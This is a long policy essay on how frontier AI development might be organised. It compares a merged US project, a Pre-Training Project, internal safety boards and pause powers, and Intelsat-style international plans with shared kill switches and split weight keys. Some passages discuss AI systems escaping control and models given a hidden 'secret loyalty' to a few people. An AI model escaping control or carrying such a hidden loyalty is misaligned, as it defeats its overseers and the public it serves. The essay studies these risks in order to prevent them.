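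A merger could ease or intensify the race with China. A country with a longer lead has more room to go slowly later, so a merger that lengthened America's lead might reduce racing. On cautious assumptions, however, pooling chips would gain only about two months after subtracting the delay from reorganising, and China might speed up in response. Hadshar and Davidson add that it would be politically hard to pause a project at the most dangerous moment if Congress had funded it to beat China, even if there were time to spare.

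### More projects, more chances of disaster

Another objection to having several projects applies even if they don't race. A reader compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some are safe AIs and others will escape control, with each extra project adding draws. If each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of producing an uncontrollable system, the chance of at least one such system would be 14 per cent with three projects and 26 per cent with six. The reader also assumed that attack is easier than defence, so a safe AI built three months earlier would offer little protection against a dangerous one.

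Davidson replied that one good project might make the others safer by finding and sharing a way to make AI safe, producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, or showing that careful development can also be profitable. Suppose that either two out of five projects solve the safety problem, or a single project has a two-in-five chance of solving it. If one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the five projects are certain to cause it, while the single project has a 60 per cent chance of doing so. But if one safe system is enough to prevent a catastrophe, the five projects are certain to prevent it, and the single project has only a 40 per cent chance. Davidson thinks the second assumption fits today's AI better, but that the first could apply once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

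The urn comparison overstates the benefit of merging. Each new model is a draw, so a single project that trains six generations also draws six times. Developers also use similar methods, so their failures would probably not be independent. The argument best supports having a developer examine each model carefully before it trains the next. A single project could do this more easily, because no domestic competitor would pass it during the delay and the government would have fewer people to persuade. Barnett and Scher also list the ability to impose safeguards centrally among the main advantages of a national project.

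John Wentworth, another reader, expected a single project to slow progress massively, and thought this the most important consideration. He argued that many groups working on nuclear fusion were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of one very large reactor design won most of the public money for about half a century. Others answered that fusion needed better magnets, materials and electronics, and that the field may have centralised because the problem was hard. Slower progress is an advantage for anyone who thinks safety research needs more time. Davidson would rather the slowdown didn't come from bureaucracy, which could also make safety work less competent. People who support a merger in order to stay ahead of China can't count slower progress as an advantage.

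### Security

A single project would have fewer systems and better protection, but attackers would also have more ways in as the number of people and buildings grew. In one hypothetical example, three companies with 100 staff each become one project with 1,000, because a government determined to beat China hires heavily.

Hadshar and Davidson expect more serious attacks on a single project because the merger would convince China that AGI matters more than anything else. One reader objected that a model of a given ability is equally worth stealing whoever built it. Hadshar and Davidson still think the merger itself would signal AGI's importance to China. If they are right, the extra protection would work better against criminals and smaller states than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

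Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers whose firm Gladstone AI advises the US government on AI security, think private companies have already failed to secure their work. After a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, Harris and Harris (2025) conclude in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer in the United States. A former OpenAI researcher told them that two flaws, which managers left unrepaired for months, would together have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights. The Harrises argue that an expert can give away a valuable training method in a ten-minute conversation, and that the United States has no real lead until it secures its developers.

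Most of their sources are anonymous and they blacked out parts of the published text, so outsiders can't check many of the claims. Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that the companies are vulnerable better than the claim that China has already robbed them:

- Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, according to a Financial Times report that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises. Level 3 keeps out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers who work for a government.
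- In July the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, as Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, recounts. If a start-up can do this, a large intelligence service almost certainly can.
- American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A merged project that sold access to its models would face the same problem.

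The distillation campaigns are also weak evidence that Chinese companies don't have the weights, since companies that had them would have less need to copy a model's answers. But Chinese intelligence agencies might hold stolen weights without sharing them with companies.

Several companies could be harder to protect than one, as a reader illustrated with made-up figures. Suppose a thief has a 50 per cent chance of success against a single project, but only a 33 per cent chance against each of three companies because the effort is divided. The chance of at least one theft from the three is then 70 per cent. To match the single project, each company would have to reduce the thief's chance to 21 per cent. This assumes that the three break-ins are independent and that all three models are equally valuable. If the companies shared government defences, a thief might be able to break into all of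 them or none, and the single project's advantage would shrink. It would also shrink if merging the companies made China try harder to steal the model.

One of the authors expects that the government could bring two to five projects up to level 4 on the RAND scale, and perhaps level 5, though nobody has tried. The companies have begun hiring from American intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*), but that is a long way from state-grade protection. The Harrises want the NSA to work with all the frontier developers, whether or not there is a national project. So their evidence mainly supports government-provided security, which several companies could receive.

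The difficulty of securing data centres is the best reason to limit the number of projects. Edouard Harris told TIME (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*) that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary standard. If every project needs a new, specially built data centre, the government can protect two projects much sooner than six. But relying on one site is also dangerous. The Harrises describe a $20,000 attack that could disable a multi-billion-dollar facility for six months.

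### Power and the risk of a coup

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project could abuse its position. Competitors have the expertise to notice abuse and a reason to expose it, and a merger would remove them. Competition also pushes companies to sell better models sooner and at lower prices, while a single project could keep its best model for itself. Since there is only one president, a single project would probably also have closer ties to the White House than any one of several companies.

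In the worst case, a small group uses the project to seize control of the government. Coups normally need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Very capable AI could do much of these people's work. The plotters would then need privileged access to the best model, or a model with a "secret loyalty", a hidden bias towards the interests of a few people. Hadshar and Davidson think a secret loyalty could be easier to install in a single project, because fewer outside experts could find it. They concede that fierce competition might also make it easier, by giving a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks. The Harrises share the worry about concentrated power, although they take the idea of a national project much more seriously. They warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

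How much a merger would add to the concentration of power depends on how concentrated power would become without one. Konwinski (2026) warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that concern for safety is already leaving a few private companies to choose who can do frontier research. That is a fair worry, but for now customers can use competition between those companies to get better terms, and a company that the government dislikes can sue the government, as Anthropic did. Neither check would do much to limit power if the government ran the only project.

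### What would change the authors' minds

Hadshar and Davidson list ways their conclusion could be wrong. The table compares the main ones with the evidence as of December 2026.

| They would reconsider if... | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The government could secure one project but not several | The companies fall short, but nobody has tried state-grade security on either arrangement |
| Regulation could not restrain Western racing | The president rejected the companies' request for a slowdown and legislation |
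| China could not speed up much | China has about 15 per cent of frontier computing, against 75 for the United States |
| Someone designed a single project with robust limits on its power | Davidson has sketched one, and nobody has tested it |
| AI takeover or the spread of dangerous weapons clearly outweighed the risk from concentrated power | They put the chance of doom from uncontrolled AI below 10 per cent, lower than many others do |
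| Centralisation turned out to be inevitable | The United States still has several private developers |

Since they wrote, the evidence in the second and third rows has shifted towards centralisation. Neither shift settles the question, because a government that regulates badly would probably also run a project badly. Hadshar and Davidson similarly say that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the choice between them. Davidson has since said that two projects would probably be better than either one or six. That fits the evidence reasonably well, because two projects leave one competitor to expose abuse, and a government could plausibly protect both.

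### The Pre-Training Project

Davidson also suggested a single project with much less power, which he called a Pre-Training Project. One organisation would do all frontier pre-training and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. The law would ban it from almost everything else, including selling AI to the public. More than five private companies would then fine-tune its models, build products and compete for customers. Electricity works similarly in places where one company owns the wires and several others sell the power.

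Suppose the project trains a model that a hospital eventually uses to write notes. The project pre-trains the model, then post-trains a version to test whether it could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. If the model passes, six companies receive it. One of them adapts it to medical work, checks that it reports doses correctly and sells it to the hospital.

| Step | Who does it | Who can stop it |
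|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The project | The project, or an outside body if the law creates one |
| Tests for catastrophic risk | The project | The project, which is judging its own work |
| Use for AI research inside the project | The project | The project, or its monitor if the monitor can see what happens inside |
| Delivery to the companies | The project | The project or the government |
| Fine-tuning and checks for a particular use | Each company | That company, for its own version only |
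| Sale to the hospital | Each company | The company, a regulator, or the hospital, which can choose another supplier |

The hospital has a real choice of supplier, but all six products share a base model, so a flaw or secret loyalty introduced in pre-training could be in every one of them. The companies selling these products would have the expertise to look for such problems, which partly makes up for the loss of competitors to the project. But they would also depend on the project for their next model, so they might hesitate to accuse it.

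Davidson doesn't specify whether the companies would receive the weights or only use the model on the project's computers. If they held the weights, they could examine the model thoroughly and the project couldn't cut them off, but thieves would have seven targets. If each target had a 20 per cent chance of losing the weights, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 79 per cent. If the project kept the weights, they would be easier to protect, but the project would have to run the model for every customer in the country. It could then watch how people used the model and cut off any company that displeased it. Either choice therefore gives up some of the security or some of the limits on power that make the design attractive.

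The division of labour has another weakness. The project needs to do its own post-training, because it can learn little about a finished model's abilities from an unfinished base model. Davidson also lets it make AI agents for its own research. It would therefore have the best AI research agents in the country, and it could use them before any company received the model. Such agents could turn a short lead into a decisive one.

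To prevent a race within the West, Davidson's design lets only one project increase the effective compute used in pre-training. The companies could still race each other in post-training. For Cursor's Composer 2.5, about 85 per cent of the computing came after the open base model, so this rule would have covered only the other 15 per cent. Part of Cursor's work was continued pre-training on code, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was legal.

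Post-training can also change a model's abilities greatly, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics. A base model could pass the project's tests and become dangerous after a company post-trains it. Requiring another test before each major release would reduce this risk. A separate regulator should run that test, because otherwise the project would have a veto over every AI product in the country.

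Prices also need a rule, because a sole supplier could charge the companies almost everything they earned. Davidson therefore wants to ban monopoly prices. Someone would have to set a fair price for a model that nobody else sells and decide how much the project may spend on the next one.

All these limits depend on enforcement. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no convincing answer. Market competition works without anyone deciding to maintain it, whereas a later government could repeal a ban on the project selling AI or lobbying politicians. The Pre-Training Project is better than an unrestricted monopoly, and its limits would be most credible if Congress, courts and a well-funded regulator could all inspect it. But a government that could build such institutions could probably also regulate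 two or three complete developers.

### Compulsory access and shared weights

Forethought's proposed rules on cheap access and on selling the weights of models trained with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would limit a leading developer without merging projects. Hadshar and Davidson think these rules, combined with outside oversight, could reduce the risk of one project dominating the world to very low levels, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

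Giving others access to a model helps more people than selling them its weights, because hospitals and small companies can use the model without owning data centres. But the leader can slow, monitor or withdraw that access. It can't take back weights it has sold, so selling weights protects competitors better, though it also means the weights could be stolen from more places. The government could reasonably apply strict security rules to buyers, which would limit sales to a few large projects.

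The weight-sharing rule would also need to stop the leader from skipping intermediate models. If the leader went straight from a model with 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute to one with 10²⁸, it would have no 10²⁷ model to sell, and competitors would get a model with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that would put them about 20 months behind instead of ten. The law could prevent this by requiring the leader to train and sell a model at the limit. It would have to count post-training too, or the leader could make most of its progress there.

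Hadshar and Davidson also suggest that several projects could each need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The reader who brought up the urn argued that rules this strict amount to centralisation. Davidson disagreed, because a body that can only refuse approval doesn't have sole control of the technology. Requiring its approval would let the government stop dangerous training while leaving competitors in place to watch each other and the government.

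### Safeguards inside a national project

If the government built a single project anyway, much would depend on how easily bad news could reach someone with the power to act. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals (such as quarterly), whenever effective compute has grown by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. OpenAI already tests for such abilities every time effective compute doubles, Anthropic every time it grows fourfold, and Google DeepMind every time it grows sixfold.

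For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff with less urgent concerns would have a formal dissent channel like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants. Complaints there are reviewed by three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a representative speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous. Whistleblower protection for contractors now covers "a substantial and specific danger". She would widen whistleblower protection to cover anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

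Any member of the technical staff could pause a training run by asking one designated colleague, who has no contact with the model and so can't fall under its influence. The employee might then have an hour to justify the pause in writing. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board would make the final decision. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. A spy could sabotage the project by pretending to be worried about safety, but a false alarm would delay it by only an hour or so.

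The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints:

1. before pre-training;
2. between pre-training and post-training;
3. before the project uses the model for its own work;
4. before the model receives more data, computing power or access to other systems.

Each time, the technical team would have to show that continuing was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. Civilian experts would sit on the board, perhaps appointed under the same rules as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates that board's five members and the Senate confirms them, with no more than three from one party. The nuclear board can only advise, but Congress would give the new board power to block the training of a model or its use inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may yet be able to prove that a very advanced model is safe, in which case following the rules would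 mean long delays.

She would separate the people who estimate risks from those who manage them. Intelligence on China would come from a separate office, so that the builders couldn't exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. An internal auditor, possibly a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its own rules. The Harrises add that overseers should talk directly to researchers, because some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. The Harrises would also let no one consult a very persuasive model alone.

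These measures are much better at preventing accidents than at preventing abuse by the people in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentration of power from her study, except to recommend planning for an attempted coup within the project, with emergency shutdowns or military intervention as possible responses. She limits the board to technical safety so that it doesn't become too powerful. If a president ordered a perfectly reliable model to spy on political opponents, the board would have no clear authority to object. Congress would need to give that authority to someone else, and the Harrises argue that such checks must exist before the project has a system worth abusing.

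## An American-led international project modelled on Intelsat

A national project would answer to one president, even if Congress attached boards and inspectors to it. An international project could give other governments a say. The most detailed plan for one is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

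In 1961 the United States was behind in the space race but ahead of the Soviet Union in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success, and that May he committed the country to a global satellite system as well as a Moon landing. The telephone company AT&T was already planning its own satellites, but most telephone traffic ran between America and Europe. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that officials didn't leave the job to AT&T because it had little reason to serve developing countries, where Washington was competing with the Soviets for influence.

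In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with 15 directors, three of them appointed by the president. COMSAT (1978) later described its task as setting up the system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable". In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each country a quota that fixed its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, such as budgets and large contracts, needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 points.

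Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so America normally needed some European support as well. But if a decision on satellite type, a budget, a contract or a launch was stuck for 60 days, 8.5 points beyond America's own were enough, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first, Early Bird, launched in April 1965. Intelsat reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing but about two years later than planned in the agreement. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade.

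In return for early control of Intelsat, America promised to renegotiate the terms later. The permanent agreement was reached in 1971 and took effect in 1973, three years after the target date. It capped any member's votes at 40 per cent and shared the excess equally among the other governors. Important decisions now needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, regardless of their share of the votes. On a board of 20, America alone could block the first route but not the second. COMSAT also stopped managing the system. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and the end of the Cold War gave Washington less reason to support it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

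Forethought offers Intelsat as a model because AGI, like satellite communication, will probably have great strategic importance but mostly commercial uses. Intelsat also shows that governments can move quickly. Only two years passed between the American law and the interim agreements, partly because few countries took part and they postponed the hardest questions. The United States chose to share control even though it could have gone ahead alone. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and had ordered the Early Bird satellite before the agreements existed.

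That last point is the most encouraging, but it depends on a telephone network's need for foreign ground stations. A call from New York to Paris needs one in France, and a worldwide network needs the consent of countries all over the world. A model trained in Texas, however, works without France's consent. America needs its allies for AI too, but mainly to make the chips.

### MacAskill's plan

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He sets a high bar for AGI, requiring among other things that it be cheaper than the relevant experts. He calls the plan a best guess, says its specifics are almost certainly wrong, and includes a draft treaty so that people can criticise the details.

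The nine founders of the proposed project are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill would like the other democracies to form a group first, so that they can bargain with the United States together, as the Europeans did in the 1960s.

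| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries only |

The founders invest in proportion to their equity. The project then works like this:

1. It hires one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be.
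2. Members may not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless the project approves. Inspectors must also verify that the model isn't gaining the ability to automate AI research.
3. Half the computing power is in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders have access to switches that shut the data centres down.
4. The model weights are encrypted, if this proves technically feasible, and only two-thirds of the founders acting together can decrypt them.
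5. A non-member is in good standing if it keeps to the same training limit and doesn't attack members. It then gets a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, trade in AI products and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty.
6. Countries that are not in good standing lose all AI-related trade.
7. The members negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

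Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The major decisions include which company to hire, when to deploy a model or release its weights, who is in good standing, and limits on the values the AI is trained to follow. One such limit would stop the AI from being loyal to a single country or person.

### What the training limit would stop

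The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP was close to the size of the largest training runs in 2026. Training Grok 3 took about 4×10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year from its release in February 2025, they would have passed the limit that autumn and reached about 7×10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. But the most expensive known runs up to July 2026 cost only hundreds of millions of dollars, and renting enough chips for 10²⁷ FLOP would cost between $1.2 billion and $5.6 billion. On that evidence, the largest runs may still be just below the limit. In 2024, Belfield forecast runs of between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2028.

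The limit would leave developers behind the leaders plenty of room to train larger models. DeepSeek-V3's 2.66 million chip-hours amount to about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, a few hundred times less than the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The rule would therefore preserve the project's advantage in size while letting others train good models, and better algorithms would make the models trained at the limit more capable every year.

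The draft treaty lets the project change the limit for this reason. The treaty doesn't list such a change among the major decisions, so the United States alone could apparently tighten the limit on everyone else.

The exemption for models that can't automate AI research reflects another idea from Forethought. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises a companion note which argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and promote useful ones such as forecasting. The note leaves open whether this is technically possible. Coding looks like the hardest case, because it is both a major commercial use of AI and a large part of AI research. A company that wanted to train a better programming model above the limit might never get permission.

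### Counting the votes

America's 52 per cent is enough to carry any ordinary decision. The allies' power to restrain it on major decisions depends on whether the total includes shares held by companies, which can buy equity but can't vote.

| Which equity counts | United States alone | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the 23%, which companies have bought | 67.5% | 87.0% |
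| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Neither the 23% nor the 10% | 77.6% | 100% |

If all equity counts, the founders together hold 67 per cent, just above the two-thirds they need, so they can pass anything they all agree on, even if everyone else opposes it. But when all the outsiders oppose a decision, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point of the equity can block it by withholding its vote.

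If companies buy the whole 23 per cent and those shares aren't counted, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and passes the two-thirds test alone. It would pass once companies had bought 22 points, or 12 if non-members' free equity isn't counted either. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members have no votes. The United States might even pass the test alone from the start, because the 23 per cent goes on sale in stages and unsold shares carry no votes.

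The founders' rule would then be the only restraint. It requires six of the nine founders to agree, so the United States would need five of the other eight, and any four of them could block it. The four chip-supplying countries could do so if they voted together. But the founders' rule appears only in MacAskill's description of the plan. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could eventually approve a release, remove a country from good standing and amend the treaty without any ally's support.

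This is almost certainly a drafting error. None of the footnotes covers how to count the votes, but the plan's summary gives the United States 52 per cent of votes as well as of equity, which fits the first row of the table. Forethought also says the aim is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions while America runs the project day to day. Either counting every share in the total or putting the founders' rule in the treaty would fix the problem. The 1964 formula is more reliable than either percentage test, because "the largest member plus 12.5 points" requires allied votes however large the leader's share becomes.

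The list of major decisions covers when to deploy a model, but doesn't clearly cover when to start using one inside the project for AI research. That could be the most important decision if AI starts to improve itself, and America could make it alone if "deploy" is read narrowly. A safety policy that the members must approve by a two-thirds vote would help, if it covered internal use.

### Why Washington might join

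Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would give up sole control of a technology in which it currently leads, so it would have to be offered a good deal in return. He suggests allies could share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee America priority access to advanced chips. Some American researchers might also be more willing to join an international project than one that answered only to a president they disliked.

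Sharing the cost is probably the weakest of these reasons. If the 10 per cent for countries in good standing is free, the United States would pay for 52 of the other 90 percentage points, or 58 per cent of the cost. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That looks high, since training Grok 4 cost $490 million in 2025, and growth of 3.5-fold a year would bring that to about $260 billion in 2030. If the whole project cost $1 trillion, including data centres, partners and other buyers would save Washington about $420 billion. But Washington currently pays almost nothing, because private investors are building the data centres.

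The supply chain is a better reason. ASML in the Netherlands makes chipmaking machines that no other company can supply, and Japanese and South Korean firms supply other essential parts. The Dutch government could threaten to withhold the machines or sell them to China. Sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if the supply of new chips stopped for a year, America would end that year with about 40 per cent of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Withholding just new ASML machines would do harm more slowly, because chip factories could keep using the ones they have.

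The allies' threats are most believable when everyone thinks AGI is near, but by then America may already have the chips it needs. Forethought acknowledges that this could weaken the allies' position. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, has the most leverage over current chip supply, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

MacAskill also lists harsher threats, including market bans, cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. He accepts that many are far from likely today, but thinks they needn't be very credible, because America would still control most of what happens and so give up little. America would give up little on ordinary decisions, but a real veto over deployment and over the AI's values is a large concession. If the veto were weak enough for Washington to grant it casually, the allies would have little reason to pay for it.

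Whether the United States would agree to such a project depends largely on how important its leaders think AI will be. If they think AI matters about as much as electricity or the internet, the case for joining rests more on sharing costs, which is hard to argue for when private money is available. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, they might give up much more for a secure supply of chips, and other countries might threaten much more. MacAskill thinks an agreement is more likely in the second case but expects the first to be closer to what happens.

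### If America took over the project

If the project builds AGI in an American data centre, the president could order soldiers to seize it. MacAskill includes the switches and the encrypted weights to discourage this.

A shut-off switch works only if the signal gets through. Soldiers who control the building can cut the outside connection, or engineers can bypass the switch. Belfield describes two sturdier options. The first is chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a signed permission, so cutting the connection would slow or stop the work. The second is chips that won't begin a training run until every party has approved it. Chipmakers still have to develop these features, and someone with physical control of the chips would have time to look for a way around them.

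Even a perfect switch would protect only the project's own chips. America has about three-quarters of the world's frontier AI computing power, much of it in private data centres, and a government prepared to break the treaty could seize some of those centres. The contracted company would probably be American, which would make its staff and records subject to American court orders.

Governments could also use the switches by mistake or in a quarrel. If each of nine governments had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one shutdown that year would be almost 9 per cent. Requiring several governments to act together would reduce that risk but make it harder to stop a seizure in time. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the plan, concedes that America might not accept shared switches. It suggests instead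 that each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. This is more acceptable to Washington because the other founders could not destroy America's chips, so it is also a weaker check on America.

Splitting the weights has a sounder mathematical basis. Shamir's secret sharing, one method mentioned in the footnotes, can divide a decryption key into nine pieces so that any six are enough to rebuild it but any five reveal nothing about it. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Similarly, the pieces of the key are points on a curve that takes six points to determine, and the key is a number that can be calculated only from the full curve.

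This protects a stored model much better than a running one. The chips normally need decrypted weights to train or run the model, so someone who controls the machines might copy the weights then. Hardware that hides data from its operators could help, but the operator here would be a government with possession of the building and the time and specialists to try to defeat that protection.

These safeguards would still make a takeover slower and more obvious. Officials and engineers would have to break an international agreement openly, some might refuse, and the allies would have grounds to stop supplying chips. These obstacles would be a serious deterrent if AGI takes years to change the balance of power, but if it takes weeks, the allies would probably respond too late.

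### The first developer as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that someone has to decide what an AGI should value and whom it should obey, and that the project's governing board is the obvious authority. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project might automate most of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a competing system. It would in effect govern the world unless it chose to give power back, perhaps by publishing the weights.

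The argument holds only if progress is very fast, continues for a long time and depends little on outsiders who could withhold something essential. Forethought says nobody can yet rule this out. A private company is the least likely to reach such a position, because its own government can watch it and take it over. An international coalition may be more likely to reach it than a single country, because it would control the whole chip supply chain and face fewer opponents. So a multilateral project could make a world government more likely while making it less likely that one person runs it.

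Forethought accepts that trade because it considers autocracy the worst danger. If one member becomes authoritarian, the others can resist. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a vote of all countries, partly because Washington would never agree to such a vote. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

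It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. But counting in multiples makes the excluded majority look small, even though the second step brings in more than seven billion people.

Voting shares would be fixed so that a country couldn't outvote the others by using AGI to quickly create huge numbers of people, perhaps digital ones. The arrangement would be temporary because designing a permanent world government is extremely hard, and people should be able to do it better with advanced AI's help.

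Intelsat is a mixed precedent for a temporary arrangement. America did give up its majority, but it had expected its technical lead to shrink and had already settled the early decisions it cared most about. After AGI its lead might grow instead, and Forethought recognises that America would then be less willing to give up its majority. The 1964 agreement also stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so delay favoured the member that preferred the old terms. MacAskill's draft sets a deadline but no consequence for missing it. A better treaty would cut America's share automatically on that date. Even then, America would be in charge for five years with its 52 per cent share, which is a long time if power can shift in months.

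### A partnership without votes

Belfield's partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies would be looser. He thinks the American government would reject any formal voting system that might produce deadlock or allow other members to outvote it. So it would consult its partners but make the decisions itself, and they could object, or leave if they were unhappy enough.

| | Intelsat in 1964 | MacAskill's plan | Belfield's partnership |
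|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | United States | United States | United States |
| Allied check on major decisions | 12.5 extra points, sometimes 8.5 | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | Consultation and the right to leave |
| Main equipment | Satellites in shared ownership | Half in the United States, half in other founders | In the United States |
| Taiwan | Joined soon after signing opened | Can join later | Partner from the start |
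| Main opponent | Soviet Union set up its own system | China invited, but not as a founder | China excluded |

His closest model is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which America developed with allies. Those that contributed more received more technology and better access. The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance for its pilot, and the partners would then decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger training run. Finished models could go to licensed companies or public bodies in each country, which would adapt them and sell access. The partnership would absorb private projects by getting the best chips first, not through a legal ban.

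The allies' only real protection is the ability to withhold their next contribution. Unlike MacAskill's vetoes, this doesn't depend on a switch working or on Washington respecting a vote, though it sounds weaker. The allies can also use it again with each generation of chips. But leaving has to hurt America more than it hurts the ally. Belfield imagines the allies starting a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers and cheap French or Scandinavian power, though he considers this very much second best. The European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years, or at most €20 billion a year, which is about half of what Anthropic alone now spends on computing. Japan and South Korea also rely on American protection against China.

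He ranks his partnership above private and national projects for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, below a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. His most persuasive argument is that the partnership would give China less reason to strike first, because a US president secretly planning to use advanced AI against China would find it much harder to hide the plan from a dozen allied governments and companies. That reassurance would be weaker if the US could restrict what its partners saw.

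### Legitimacy, China and bureaucracy

The nine founding countries have about 9 per cent of the world's population. MacAskill admits that this arrangement is unjust to everyone else, but defends it because the likely alternative is control by the United States alone, which has about 4 per cent. For people outside the founding countries, the improvement is modest. If every country were in good standing, India would receive about 0.9 per cent of the equity free, less than the 1 per cent of investment that earns a seat on the board. Bangladesh and Nigeria would each receive much less.

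Non-members would also depend on the founders for their good standing. A country that lost it would lose AI-related trade, which could be almost everything it buys or sells if AI does most work. This threat would make the training limit easier to enforce, but it would give the founders enormous power over countries with no votes. Requiring an independent court to confirm each expulsion would make this fairer without giving authoritarian governments control of the AI.

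China could join and buy shares, which makes MacAskill's plan more open than Belfield's. It would gain the right to buy frontier chips, which is valuable because it can't currently get enough of them. Even if it bought the entire 23 per cent, though, the founders could pass every major decision without it. In exchange it would have to limit its own training runs and trust the project's promise about its sovereignty, when the project might soon be too powerful to punish for breaking that promise. Beijing would have good reason to refuse, and the trade ban would then give it another reason to race. Belfield excludes China because he thinks the risk of espionage is too great. He would still use the partnership to reassure China, by sharing selected test results and perhaps allowing inspections.

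Limiting the allies to votes on a few matters, the usual answer to worries about bureaucracy, would not guarantee efficiency. Intelsat's record partly supports the approach, because its committee took most decisions unanimously and the satellites worked. But Early Bird was on order before the committee existed, and the worldwide network was late. The F-35 programme became notorious for delays and extra costs even though America was firmly in charge.

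MacAskill has become more doubtful about the plan since he first wrote it. According to a footnote in Forethought's newsletter version, he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that commercial incentives will make companies solve the problem of getting AI to behave as intended. Both changes weaken the case for an international monopoly. He still thinks the details are worth working out in advance, in case a sudden crisis makes governments want such a project before anyone has had time to check its voting rules.

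## Other international designs, from a world monopoly to a treaty among many developers

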